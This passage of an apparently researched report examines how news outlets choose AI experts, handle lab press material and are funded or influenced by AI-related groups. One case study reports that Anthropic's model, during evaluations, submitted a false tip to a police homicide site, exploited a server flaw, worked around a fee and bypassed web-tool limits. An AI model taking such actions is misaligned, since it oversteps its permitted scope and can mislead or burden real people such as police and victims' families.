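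The study apparently gave each scholar a single label for the whole period, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. If a professor appeared in the news often in 2005 and joined Google in 2014, the articles from 2005 would count as coverage of an industry-affiliated scholar. A stronger test would compare the same person's news mentions before and after joining a company. Even that test would have to allow for a third possibility, that a breakthrough in, say, speech recognition attracts reporters and employers at the same time.

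### Women among the experts

Across the US and UK, 18 of the 300 scholars (6%) were women. They received 4.2% of the citations and 6.7% of the news mentions, so their share of press attention was about what their numbers would predict. In the US, the eight women received 11.4% of the mentions, more than twice as many per person as the men, and the US model associated being a woman with about four times more mentions. In the UK, the ten women received 1.4% of the mentions, about a fifth as many per person as the men.

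With eight women in one country and ten in the other, a single well-known researcher could account for much of this difference. The figures are therefore poor evidence that American reporters favour women or that British ones avoid them. They do show that a newsroom choosing its experts from the field's most cited researchers will find very few women to call.

Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026) studied a wider range of people in *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* ("Who can speak about artificial intelligence?"). They analysed 311 articles with AI in the headline that the Spanish newspapers *El País* and *El Mundo* published online in the first half of 2025. Of the 529 human sources they identified, about 49% came from companies and the professions, 31% from universities and research, and 13% from government. The academic share is close to the German figure.

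Women made up 26.8% of these sources, with almost no difference between the two newspapers. Their share varied much more by subject, from 18.9% in strictly technological stories to 37.1% in stories about health and 40.4% in stories about education. Women were slightly more common than average in articles that presented AI mainly as a threat (29.6%) and less common in those about competition between states (20.2%).

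The 6% and 27% figures cover different groups, so the increase is not a sign of progress since 2019. The 6% describes the most cited AI academics, while the 27% covers everyone the newspapers used as a source, including ministers, executives and teachers. According to Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, women make up about 29% of the people in Spanish news generally, so AI coverage is only a little below the norm.

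They also suggest that reporters' habits may amplify the technology sector's gender imbalance. That is possible, but they do not compare the 18.9% with the share of women among Spain's AI specialists. If only 15% of those specialists were women, the newspapers' share would be slightly higher than the field's.

Science reporting elsewhere has come closer to gender balance. ANU Fenner School's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026) reports that women were 45% of the people quoted in a study of Australian print and online science news from 2018 to 2022, up from 20% in earlier studies. The study also found that journalists' gender was related to the gender of the people they quoted. In the Spanish sample, men wrote 58.5% of the articles on AI and women 15.1%, while most of the rest came from agencies or carried only the newspaper's name. If the Australian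 relationship holds in Spain, some of the imbalance among AI sources may result from who is assigned to cover technology.

### Open letters as news events

Researchers whom reporters would never call individually can make the news together by signing an open letter. The letter gives a newsroom a date, a short text to quote and a list of people to call, which makes it an information subsidy much like a press release. The best-known signatories still attract most of the attention, but reporters can find dozens of less familiar names on the list.

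Warnings about AI became prominent in the French press in 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Musk and many other well-known people signed an open letter on autonomous weapons. In 13,795 articles published by nine national newspapers between 2012 and mid-2022, groups of words connected with experts' warnings were unusually common in 2015. The letter received wide coverage, and many articles took up the issues it raised.

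The letter seems to have helped put risk on the agenda, but the French data show only the timing of the articles about risk, not how many would have appeared without it. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* found that warnings from individual experts had already begun to spread on Twitter the year before the letter. French coverage of AI as a whole peaked later, in 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy. Far more articles appeared then than around the time of the letter.

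The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems drew a larger public response. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, wrote it. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), the institute personally contacted hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures and collected their signatures weeks before publication. Reporters therefore received a letter that experts had already signed. The paper attributes the letter's fame to the credibility these names gave it.

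Just after the letter asked AI labs to stop, in April 2023, German newspapers began giving more room to AI developers and people who spoke about ethics, and less to ordinary users of ChatGPT. Some of those developers had presumably signed the letter. Lüders and colleagues suggest that it changed the public view of language models from a handy everyday tool to a powerful and possibly dangerous technology, which called for expert judgement.

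The change did not last, and the monthly numbers are small. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, two weeks before the letter appeared, which gave reporters another reason to call developers. Lüders and colleagues say only that the letter "might" explain the shift, and their data do not support a stronger claim.

Reporters can also learn less from a signature than it seems. *Why They're Worried* observes that coverage tended to treat the signatories as a single group of supporters, although it was unclear how far they agreed with the text. A second statement, in May 2023, was even shorter. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed its one sentence, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a retired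 professor and pioneer of the field, but also two heads of AI labs, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A reporter who wanted a critic of the labs therefore could not pick just any name from the list.

### The mathematicians' statements of 2026

Two statements by mathematicians show how much the choice of signatories can matter. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warned governments against believing the hype about AI's mathematical abilities. It appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 150 professors backed it. Harris (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that one motive was concern about AI claims "amplified by industry PR and repeated uncritically by mass media".

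The second statement was written much faster. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark was harming the discipline. One of them, Maryna Viazovska, is a woman. According to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the text grew out of a week of discussions, and the signatories did not consult as broadly as for the Leiden Declaration because they considered the matter urgent.

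The mathematicians also timed their declaration well for the press. Howlett (2026) reported in the *Scientific American* article *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, three days before the declaration. *The Economist* ran an article about the declaration on the day of its release, and *Le Monde* published a French version of the text. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

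Thousands of people signed the declaration, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who argued that the medallists' objections "will not age well" because the idea of mathematical understanding has changed before. The site also pointed readers to a post by Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, on why he had not signed. Articles that relied on the declaration alone would have missed this disagreement.

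Studies have measured how the letters of 2015 and 2023 affected coverage, but apparently none has yet done so for the medallists' statement. The statement concerned the future of mathematics and other intellectual work, so any effect on coverage of extinction or misuse would probably be indirect.

### Neglect or good judgement?

In the 2019 figures, more than half of the leading scholars in both countries never appeared in the news, and those who did were seldom the most cited. Reporters may be ignoring good experts, or they may be choosing sensibly, since citation counts were never meant to identify good sources. A paper can collect thousands of citations for a technique that other programmers use, and its author may have nothing useful to say about AI in hospitals. A researcher at a company may have seen the system a story is about and be able to explain it in a sentence.

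The mathematician Terence Tao is a good example of the second case. Coda Story attributes his position as de facto spokesperson for mathematicians to his ability to communicate with both specialists and the public. He is also a Fields medallist, so reporters who call him get real expertise as well as clear communication.

But journalists can rely too much on even an excellent source. In May 2026, OpenAI published a video in which Tao praised the potential of its products for research. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported that Michael Harris, a professor at Columbia University and co-author of the Leiden Declaration, called Tao generous but told the news agency AFP that it was "not healthy" to keep turning to the same person as the voice of mathematics. By September, Tao had grown more worried about the companies, referred on his blog to "that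 infamous advertisement", and signed the medallists' declaration. A newspaper that relied on him alone might have reported that mathematicians went from welcoming AI in spring to fearing it in autumn, when much of the change was in one man's opinion.

Scholars' own choices also affect who becomes a source. Michael Wooldridge, who headed computer science at Oxford, told the Reuters Institute team that he now saw commenting on AI as part of his role. Kate Devlin of King's College London said she spoke to the public to correct misconceptions. Other academics avoid the press. The 2019 study did not record who turned down interviews, so some of the scholars with no mentions may have declined several requests.

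Good judgement can explain why a reporter calls a particular person, but it does not explain very well why coverage is so concentrated. It is hard to believe that only about ten of Britain's 150 most cited AI academics could explain their subject. Journalists also return to familiar names because they are short of time, and some reuse quotations from other articles, so a scholar who has had a few good appearances can get more without anyone judging their suitability again.

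The preference for insiders is a particular problem in stories about AI risk. A scholar who works at an AI lab may know more about an unreleased model than any outsider, but the lab has an interest in how dangerous the model sounds. That interest may influence the story, as the favourable articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample suggest. Calling a highly cited professor instead does not fully solve the problem, because the professor may never have had access to the model. Reporters therefore need both kinds of source. Former employees may be valuable partly because they have inside knowledge and no longer answer to the company.

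## What reporters say about finding AI stories

Counts of sources show that reporters return to a few familiar people, and interviews with reporters help explain why. In studies of technology or AI journalism, researchers have asked journalists in Britain and Canada how they choose subjects, whom they call and how they deal with technology companies. The studies cover how information gets from sources to newsrooms and then into stories. Most predate ChatGPT, and all depend on what journalists notice about their own work and are willing to admit.

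### Reviews, traffic and press releases

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2020), in *Balancing Product Reviews, Traffic Targets, and Industry Criticism*, interviewed British technology journalists and editors about their daily routines. They analysed the answers using the "hierarchy of influences", a model that sorts the pressures on news into levels. The innermost level is the individual reporter's training and interests. The next levels, moving outward, are the routines of the job, such as deadlines; the news organisation and its need for income; outside institutions, such as companies and advertisers; and the beliefs of the wider society, such as the belief that new technology means progress.

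The model helps explain how a sceptical reporter can end up writing friendly coverage. Suppose she suspects that a company's new AI assistant makes serious mistakes. Testing it properly would take a week, but her editor expects two stories a day and the site earns much of its money from gadget reviews. She also needs the same company to send her its next gadget so that she can review it before her rivals do. Pressure at each level makes the critical story a little harder to write, even though nobody has told her to drop it.

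Brennen and colleagues describe journalists who manage such pressures strategically, but still conclude that technology journalism is "interlaced with the technology industry" in ways that may undercut calls for more critical and independent reporting.

The same three researchers, with Anne Schulz, also interviewed British technology journalists for the Reuters Institute's 2019 factsheet. Several who worked for tabloids or online-only outlets had to meet regular traffic targets, which encouraged them to return to reliable topics when time was short. These targets do not always help companies, since a frightening story about AI may attract as many readers as a positive one about a new phone.

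One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some interviewees strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. They may have worked for different kinds of outlet, or some may have been embarrassed to admit using press releases, but interviews alone cannot show which explanation is right. The two British projects also share most of their authors and may share interviewees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

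### AI on the business desk

The most detailed accounts come from Canada, where a research team interviewed 14 journalists between June and September 2021. *Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées*, a master's thesis by Blottiere (2022), draws on these interviews. *Entraîner l'actualité* ("Training the News"), a longer study by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, also uses them and analyses 7,244 articles on AI that five Canadian publications ran between 2012 and 2021.

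Nearly 45% of the French-language articles appeared in the business pages. (The English-language data did not list each article's section.) Interviewees said newspapers treated technology as a branch of business. *La Presse*, a Montreal newspaper, once had a separate technology section but closed it because it brought in too little advertising. Its technology stories then moved to the business pages, where reporters are more likely to ask who raised money and which industries will benefit.

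Business reporters can also check whether a product exists. One journalist recalled that around 2016, companies such as Element AI, a Montreal start-up, were promising that AI would transform industry. His boss assigned three journalists to find Quebec companies already using it. They found almost nothing, and he concluded that they had been fooled for two years. A company that dehydrated fruit told him its AI system would take over the production line any day, but it was not ready when he visited. He wrote the article and then held it back. When he called again in 2021, the system was still not running.

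For years, this reporting would not have shown up in a content analysis. Dandurand and colleagues conclude that the newsroom did not consider the failure of AI projects newsworthy. That seems a little too strong, because the newsroom also decided to stop glorifying AI and to insist on concrete examples. The article eventually appeared, after the interview, with the failures in its final section.

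The interviewees may not be typical, since the team contacted the journalists most visible in AI coverage, and 13 of the 14 were men. One said that the press presents new technologies in a "wow" way 90% of the time, which is an insider's impression and not a measurement.

### The usual contacts

A Canadian freelancer described taking on a subject at 10 a.m. and having to deliver the article by 6 p.m. He sometimes wanted to find a new expert, but called the usual ones because he lacked time. Another journalist looked up who had appeared in earlier articles, and recognised that this kept the same people in the news. When the researchers asked who was missing from AI coverage, most of the journalists had no answer. One said the reason was obvious, since he did not write about those people himself.

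British journalists gave similar reasons why mentions are concentrated among a few academics. One told the Reuters Institute that reporters who find somebody with "a plausible manner" tend to "stick to them for maybe too long". A tabloid reporter said that reusing other outlets' material was "bridging the line with stealing". Reused quotations also distort source counts. If five sites repeat one remark by a professor, a researcher will count five appearances even though only one reporter spoke to her.

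Accuracy is a better reason than convenience for relying on AI developers. A Canadian journalist asked who could explain AI better than the people making it, and saw quoting them as a way to avoid errors on a highly technical subject. This argument is good for questions about how a system works, but much weaker for questions about whether the government should fund it or whether workers will suffer from it.

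Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) argue in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* that prominent computer scientists also appear in the news as "spokespeople" for a network of universities, companies and public bodies. Canada's federal government has committed more than $1 billion to AI, and some of the same researchers hold senior posts in the organisations that distribute or receive public money. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, founded the research institute Mila, helped found Element AI and was scientific director of IVADO, another research organisation. A reader who sees him described as a professor may not realise how many institutions have a stake in what he says.

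Blottiere gives an example from early 2022, when *La Presse* reported that Quebec ranked seventh in the world for AI, ahead of France and Israel, in a study by the British firm Tortoise Media. Forum IA Québec, which promotes AI adoption, had commissioned the study, and its chief executive told the newspaper she was impressed by the results. The article closed with Bengio's view that governments should invest more in AI. This article fits the argument about networks well, but about three weeks later *La Presse* published a reply by Mahdi Khelfaoui, a professor who specialises in measuring scientific research and who called the ranking pseudo-scientific.

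In the articles the Canadian team studied, Bengio's name appeared 491 times, compared with 71 for Stephen Hawking, the most frequently mentioned critic of AI. But these numbers are less dramatic than the team's argument, because Bengio's mentions came from 344 articles, or about 5% of the total.

Dandurand and colleagues also class Bengio among the "pro-AI experts", although they note that he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. In their view, the letter drew attention away from existing harms and promoted "responsible AI". But if both praise and alarm count as promotion, it seems that little a computer scientist could tell a reporter would count against the theory.

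### Where reporters look for information

*From Hype to Reality* (Fermiano and Goerg, 2025) reports a more recent survey, which covers many more countries in less depth. Fermiano and Goerg questioned 90 journalists in 32 countries between June and September 2024 for the Pulitzer Center, which trains and supports reporters who cover AI. Each journalist could name several sources of information.

| Source of information on AI | Share of journalists |
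|---|---|
| News sites | 63% |
| Academic journals | 49% |
| Social media posts by scientists or academic institutions | 42% |
| Social media posts by news sites | 38% |
| Social media posts by technology companies | 32% |
| Reports by non-governmental organisations | 32% |
| Technology industry public relations | 31% |
| Social media posts by non-governmental organisations | 27% |
| Social media posts by influencers in the field | 26% |

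Only 31% named industry public relations, yet experts whom Fermiano and Goerg interviewed separately thought that journalists often relied on press releases and industry events. One complained that when a legal scholar has something to say about AI, the journalist is "already in the company's conference". Both accounts could be right, because a reporter who reads a company's announcement after another news site has rewritten it will name that site as her source. The survey therefore cannot show how much of the information originally came from companies.

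Only a few of the 12 experts were optimistic about AI, and the largest group saw its effects as mostly negative. But the experts also found fault with critical journalism. One described reporters who suspect that a technology is harmful but don't know why, and call an expert for a quick account of what is wrong with it. Articles reported this way may quote a critic without explaining the problem well.

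The journalists volunteered for the survey, and half had never written a story about AI, so the percentages are a rough guide at best to the habits of AI reporters. They also cover only where journalists look for stories, not how carefully they check what they find. If a researcher posts on X that a chatbot lied to its testers, for example, a reporter would need to confirm who runs the account and whether that person did the test before writing about it. The reporter would also need the full exchange, because the testers may have told the chatbot to lie, and ideally a second researcher who could repeat the result.

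### How a lab supplies a story

Labs sometimes release a model with no warning, but a planned launch gives reporters much more material. Suppose a lab is releasing a model on Thursday. On Monday, its press officer offers the story to a few reporters under embargo, giving them the information early if they agree not to publish it before the release. On Tuesday, executives and researchers present the results in a video briefing and take questions.

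The reporters then receive the blog post, in which the lab promotes the model. They may also get the system card, a longer document describing how the lab tested the model and what risks it found. On Wednesday, one of the reporters gets twenty minutes with the chief executive. She finishes her article that evening because her rivals have the same material and will also publish at 10 a.m.

The embargo gives the reporter time for some checks. She can compare the blog post with the system card to see whether a model the lab calls "our safest yet" did worse on any of the tests. She can check whether the lab tested its older models under the same conditions, and if she has early access, she can try the new one herself. An outside researcher could help her more, but the embargo may prevent her from sharing the documents. She cannot repeat the lab's tests of whether the model helps people make biological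 weapons, or find out which results the lab left out.

A lab can also decide which of its researchers a reporter meets. An English-speaking journalist told the Canadian team that some leading researchers could no longer talk directly to the press, even when they also had university posts, apparently because of confidentiality agreements. Companies put forward the people they preferred, and might make the person a reporter wanted available only around an announcement or product launch.

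Journalists can accept even simple figures without challenging them. At a seminar described in the Reuters Institute's *Methodologies for tracking and reporting AI* (2024), the investigative reporter Hilke Schellmann said that when a company calls its product 90% accurate, "we just take that". Schellmann thought this was because AI seems so complex and few outsiders can put the claims into perspective. Such a figure may mean very little, since a hiring tool that rejects everybody is 90% accurate if 90 out of 100 applicants are unsuitable for the job.

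### When press releases exaggerate

The best measurements of how exaggeration gets from press releases into the news come from health research. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They matched each release with its scientific paper and any resulting news stories, 668 in all.

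The researchers compared press releases and news stories with the original papers and looked for three kinds of exaggeration. A release or story could give readers more direct advice than the paper did. It could present a correlation as a cause, for example by changing "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk". Or it could apply a finding from animals or cells to humans when the paper had not.

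| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animal findings applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the percentages. For causal claims, 81% of stories were exaggerated when the press release was, compared with 18% when it wasn't. The share of exaggerated stories was therefore 4.5 times higher, while the odds were roughly 20 times higher (about 4.3 to 1, compared with 0.2 to 1).

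In many cases, reporters probably copied the exaggeration from press releases, but the study is observational and can't confirm this. Some papers may invite exaggeration, so that a press officer and a reporter who never read the release make the same mistake separately. Sumner and colleagues consider this less likely because other research has found that press releases are the main source of science news. They hold scientists largely responsible, since universities rarely issue a release without the scientists' approval.

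Exaggeration did not clearly help universities get coverage. For causal claims, 57% of exaggerated releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also about seven percentage points for the other two types of exaggeration. None of these differences was statistically significant, although a small real effect is possible. There was also no sign that caveats put reporters off.

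Press offices may be able to exaggerate less. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported that press releases made fewer exaggerated causal claims after earlier research on health news. The timing alone does not show that the research caused the change.

The counts of AI sources in Britain, Germany and the United States did not match articles with press releases in this way, so they cannot show how often reporters repeat a lab's exaggerations. A similar study of AI would need a different baseline, because a university's press release usually describes a paper that other scientists have reviewed, whereas an AI lab may write both the blog post and the system card. Researchers could measure whether the blog post and the news made stronger claims than the system card, but they would miss any exaggeration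 in the card itself. The health figures make it plausible that reporters repeat AI labs' overstatements, but there is no good reason to expect the same percentages.

### Finding people inside companies

Some reporters try to get around the press office. For an investigation of AI hiring tools, Schellmann spoke to former employees of companies in the field, employment lawyers and psychologists who study the workplace. Conferences also helped, because chief executives who had not answered messages were sometimes at their company's booth, and other people in the industry were happy to talk.

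Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, described a similar approach in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's interview *'Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell'* (2025). She relies heavily on LinkedIn, where current and former employees list their jobs, and on the encrypted messaging service Signal. For each investigation, she keeps a spreadsheet that lists every source, whether they have replied, the interview notes and the terms of the conversation, such as whether she can use the information without naming the source or the conversation is off the record. Her main advice is never to assume that somebody will refuse to talk.

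Hao also recommends sending the subjects of a story a thorough "no surprises" email before publication, in countries where the practice makes sense. The email tells them what the story will say about them, so they can respond or correct mistakes. This is a useful check on the accounts of insiders, who may have seen only part of a company or left it on bad terms.

Both reporters described long investigations, which are getting harder to fund. Hao told GIJN that American newsrooms were less and less willing to pay for in-depth work and that many colleagues had left to join technology companies' communications teams. Those companies gain press officers who know how a newsroom works, and the remaining reporters have less time to find sources outside the companies.

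## Where particular stories came from and who paid for them

Each case report below traces one published story about AI back to the people who supplied it or paid for it, whereas interviews and surveys describe how reporters usually work. The cases provide little evidence of how readers interpreted the stories.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the page's form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

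The police learned of this 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. On 9 October the company published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web tool. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, explaining that they had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems.

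The police named themselves in a statement the same day. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) apparently relied on the police account, because at 3:08 p.m. it still described Anthropic's report as forthcoming, although the report's web page gives a publication time of 12:09 p.m. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) credited The Verge, which had got the story from the local station 6abc. Some facts were lost as outlets repeated the story. Mitchell wrote that the model's identity was unknown, but an Associated Press story published in Fortune the same day, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), named the model.

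The Associated Press also reported the only outside check, in which police searched the website's tip records, found the submission marked as spam and confirmed that it had never reached them. The police record corroborates that the tip existed and supports the view that it did little damage. Readers had only Anthropic's word for everything else, including the task the model was working on and the "minimal real-world impact" of the other cases. Reporters could not easily check with the other organisations because Anthropic had not named them.

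The story attributed the information to "authorities and Anthropic", so readers could at least see where it came from, but the emphasis in the news differed from that in the company's report. Anthropic rated all four kinds of behaviour as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. A fake murder tip is easier to picture than a link shortener, and Fortune put the police statement about "real victims, grieving families" in its headline. A lab that publishes its own failures chooses the date and most of the facts, but it cannot be sure of favourable coverage.

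### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, reported that month in its newsletter *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

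A reporter can confirm that Coxon worked at Anthropic and left. The charge of irresponsible conduct is harder to check, but internal documents or other employees might support or contradict it. Nobody can verify a forecast of extinction in the same way. Hubinger's estimate shows that a colleague shared Coxon's worry, but the two may have formed their views from the same evidence and conversations. Giving up a job suggests that a person sincerely believes their warning, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

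It is also hard to say how much of the surge came from the resignation, because the Fields medallists published their declaration that month and OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models. To separate the effects of these stories, a researcher would have to find out who reported the resignation first, which outlets followed, and whether attention rose before the other stories appeared.

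### The NBC reporter and the Tarbell Center

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career journalists to work in established newsrooms. Tarbell gets part of its money from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter and one of the groups mentioned in the story.

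Tani reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the author, not about the reporting. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI had a point, because readers should have had that disclosure from the start, but its absence does not make the story wrong. OpenAI declined to discuss the complaint with Tani.

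Tarbell's fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, describes a fellowship with a stipend of up to $70,000 and a nine-month placement at a major newsroom. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's largest donor is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It has close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

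Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates the funding from what fellows write, and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said that the newsrooms' own editors guide the fellows.

Even with a perfect firewall, Tarbell would still choose who gets a fellowship and that the subject will be AI. A newsroom with an extra AI reporter will probably run more AI stories, whatever angle the reporter takes. The Washington Examiner makes a similar point about NBC, which took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Tarbell says it selects for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That may be sincere, but people disagree about what understanding AI involves. An applicant who dismisses extinction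 warnings as marketing might look poorly informed to a selector who takes them seriously.

The evidence that funding changed what fellows wrote is weak. The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent subjects, but it did not compare them with articles by other AI reporters. Its list also includes deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which newspapers also cover without funding from effective altruists. Some stories were favourable to AI. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post* wrote about a Chinese company whose research had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later about the effect of flattering chatbots on mental health.

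Independent judges of the dispute were hard to find. Semafor, which published Tani's article, disclosed that it had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow. Coefficient Giving's director of communications used to be executive editor of *Time*, which has had four fellows. An expert on media ethics in non-profits declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations. Tani thought that the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, but that editors should think twice about accepting reporters paid by a group with a position on the subject.

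### OpenAI buys a talk show

An AI company can also buy the outlet. In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying TBPN, a daily internet talk show on which two former start-up founders interview technology executives. The opinion piece *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The show reached about 70,000 viewers per episode.

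OpenAI promised to respect TBPN's editorial independence and described its aim as "a real, constructive conversation" about the changes AI brings. Because the purchase was public, viewers can find out who owns the show more easily than NBC's readers could find out who paid its reporter. The effect on the content may be harder to detect. A writer Futrelle quotes considered the show "indistinguishable from marketing" before OpenAI bought it. If that is right, comparing episodes from before and after the sale might reveal no change, because there was little criticism to remove.

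Owning a publication does not guarantee an audience. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz started a technology publication, Future.com, in 2021 and closed it less than a year and a half later.

### A news site with no reporters

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an email from "Michael Chen", a reporter who wanted his comments on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen wrote for a site called The Wire by Acutus, already had a headline, and would accept only written answers. Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a non-profit that investigates AI companies.

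In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston examined the site's 94 articles and its publicly visible code. Detection software classified 69% of the articles as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written. The code contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and fields for an "AI interviewer", which would explain why nobody could find Michael Chen. The site had published all 42 articles that an automated reviewer had marked as needing revision. A Harvard Business School professor who gave the site comments believed that a group of independent journalists ran it.

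This part of the investigation is strong because any visitor could inspect the site's code, although detection software makes mistakes. It is less clear who ran the site. Only four posts on X linked to it, and the president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, had posted or shared two of them. He was also a source in one of the site's articles, and its coverage often suited the firm's clients.

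Johnston then connected Novus with Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded the committee. About 15% of the site's articles concerned AI, and those tended to make the same arguments as the committee and its allies. Johnston had no record of a payment. He wrote in his headline that the committee "appears to be" funding the site, and he wrote "if I'm right" before drawing his conclusions.

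### Who funds the committee

Johnston called Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", but the donors listed in public records are individuals. Gizmodo, citing Federal Election Commission records, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million in 2025. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

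Several articles describe it as a $125 million committee. Fortune (2025) put the network's planned size at $100 million when it launched, while Inc. (2026) reported that the main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million. If that total and the reported donations are right, four people supplied almost all of the main committee's money.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future. Leading the Future also denied ever receiving OpenAI money. But the head of its non-profit arm, Build American AI, had told Transformer in text messages that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say". He may have been speaking loosely about Brockman. Public records cannot settle this because the non-profit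 arm does not have to name its donors.

Transformer itself began within the Tarbell Center, so groups worried about AI risk helped pay for some of the reporting on the industry's political money. That does not undermine the text messages, which Transformer quoted directly and put to both organisations before publication.

### How "appears to be" became "was"

People stated the accusation with more certainty as it spread. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* credited Johnston but gave no sign of checking his findings independently. Futurism was more careful and called the connection "not a smoking gun". The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) then announced in a press release that Johnston's group had "exposed that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site". A reporter who started from that press release could not have told from it that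 the claim was once a guess.

By August, both OpenAI and the committee had distanced themselves from the site, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found that it had published nothing new since the exposure. The site had drawn almost no traffic, and more people probably read about it than read its articles, so it is poor evidence that fake news outlets change opinion about AI. Some of its settings encouraged AI systems to collect the articles, which might have spread the material further, but there is no evidence that this happened.

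Build American AI's use of anonymous accounts is better documented. Johnston's group and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed several such accounts on X, and Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was responsible, which is much stronger evidence than a name on a client list.

### Publishers that license their work to AI companies

Licensing and revenue-sharing deals are the most widespread and most openly commercial financial tie between AI companies and news publishers. By May 2025, several dozen publishers had signed licensing agreements with OpenAI or revenue-sharing agreements with the search company Perplexity, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *Journalism Zero* (2025). Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles, for example to train a model or to answer questions about the news, so a publisher may receive money from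 a company its reporters are investigating.

For its study, the Tow Center interviewed 34 people, most of them from news organisations, between May and October 2024. Their opinions of the deals ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money". Earlier dealings with technology companies had made many of them wary. Google and Facebook had each promised $1 billion for news over three years, and both later cut back. Publishers still felt they had to work with these companies. One executive called the platforms "crucial partners" while discussing how to defend against them.

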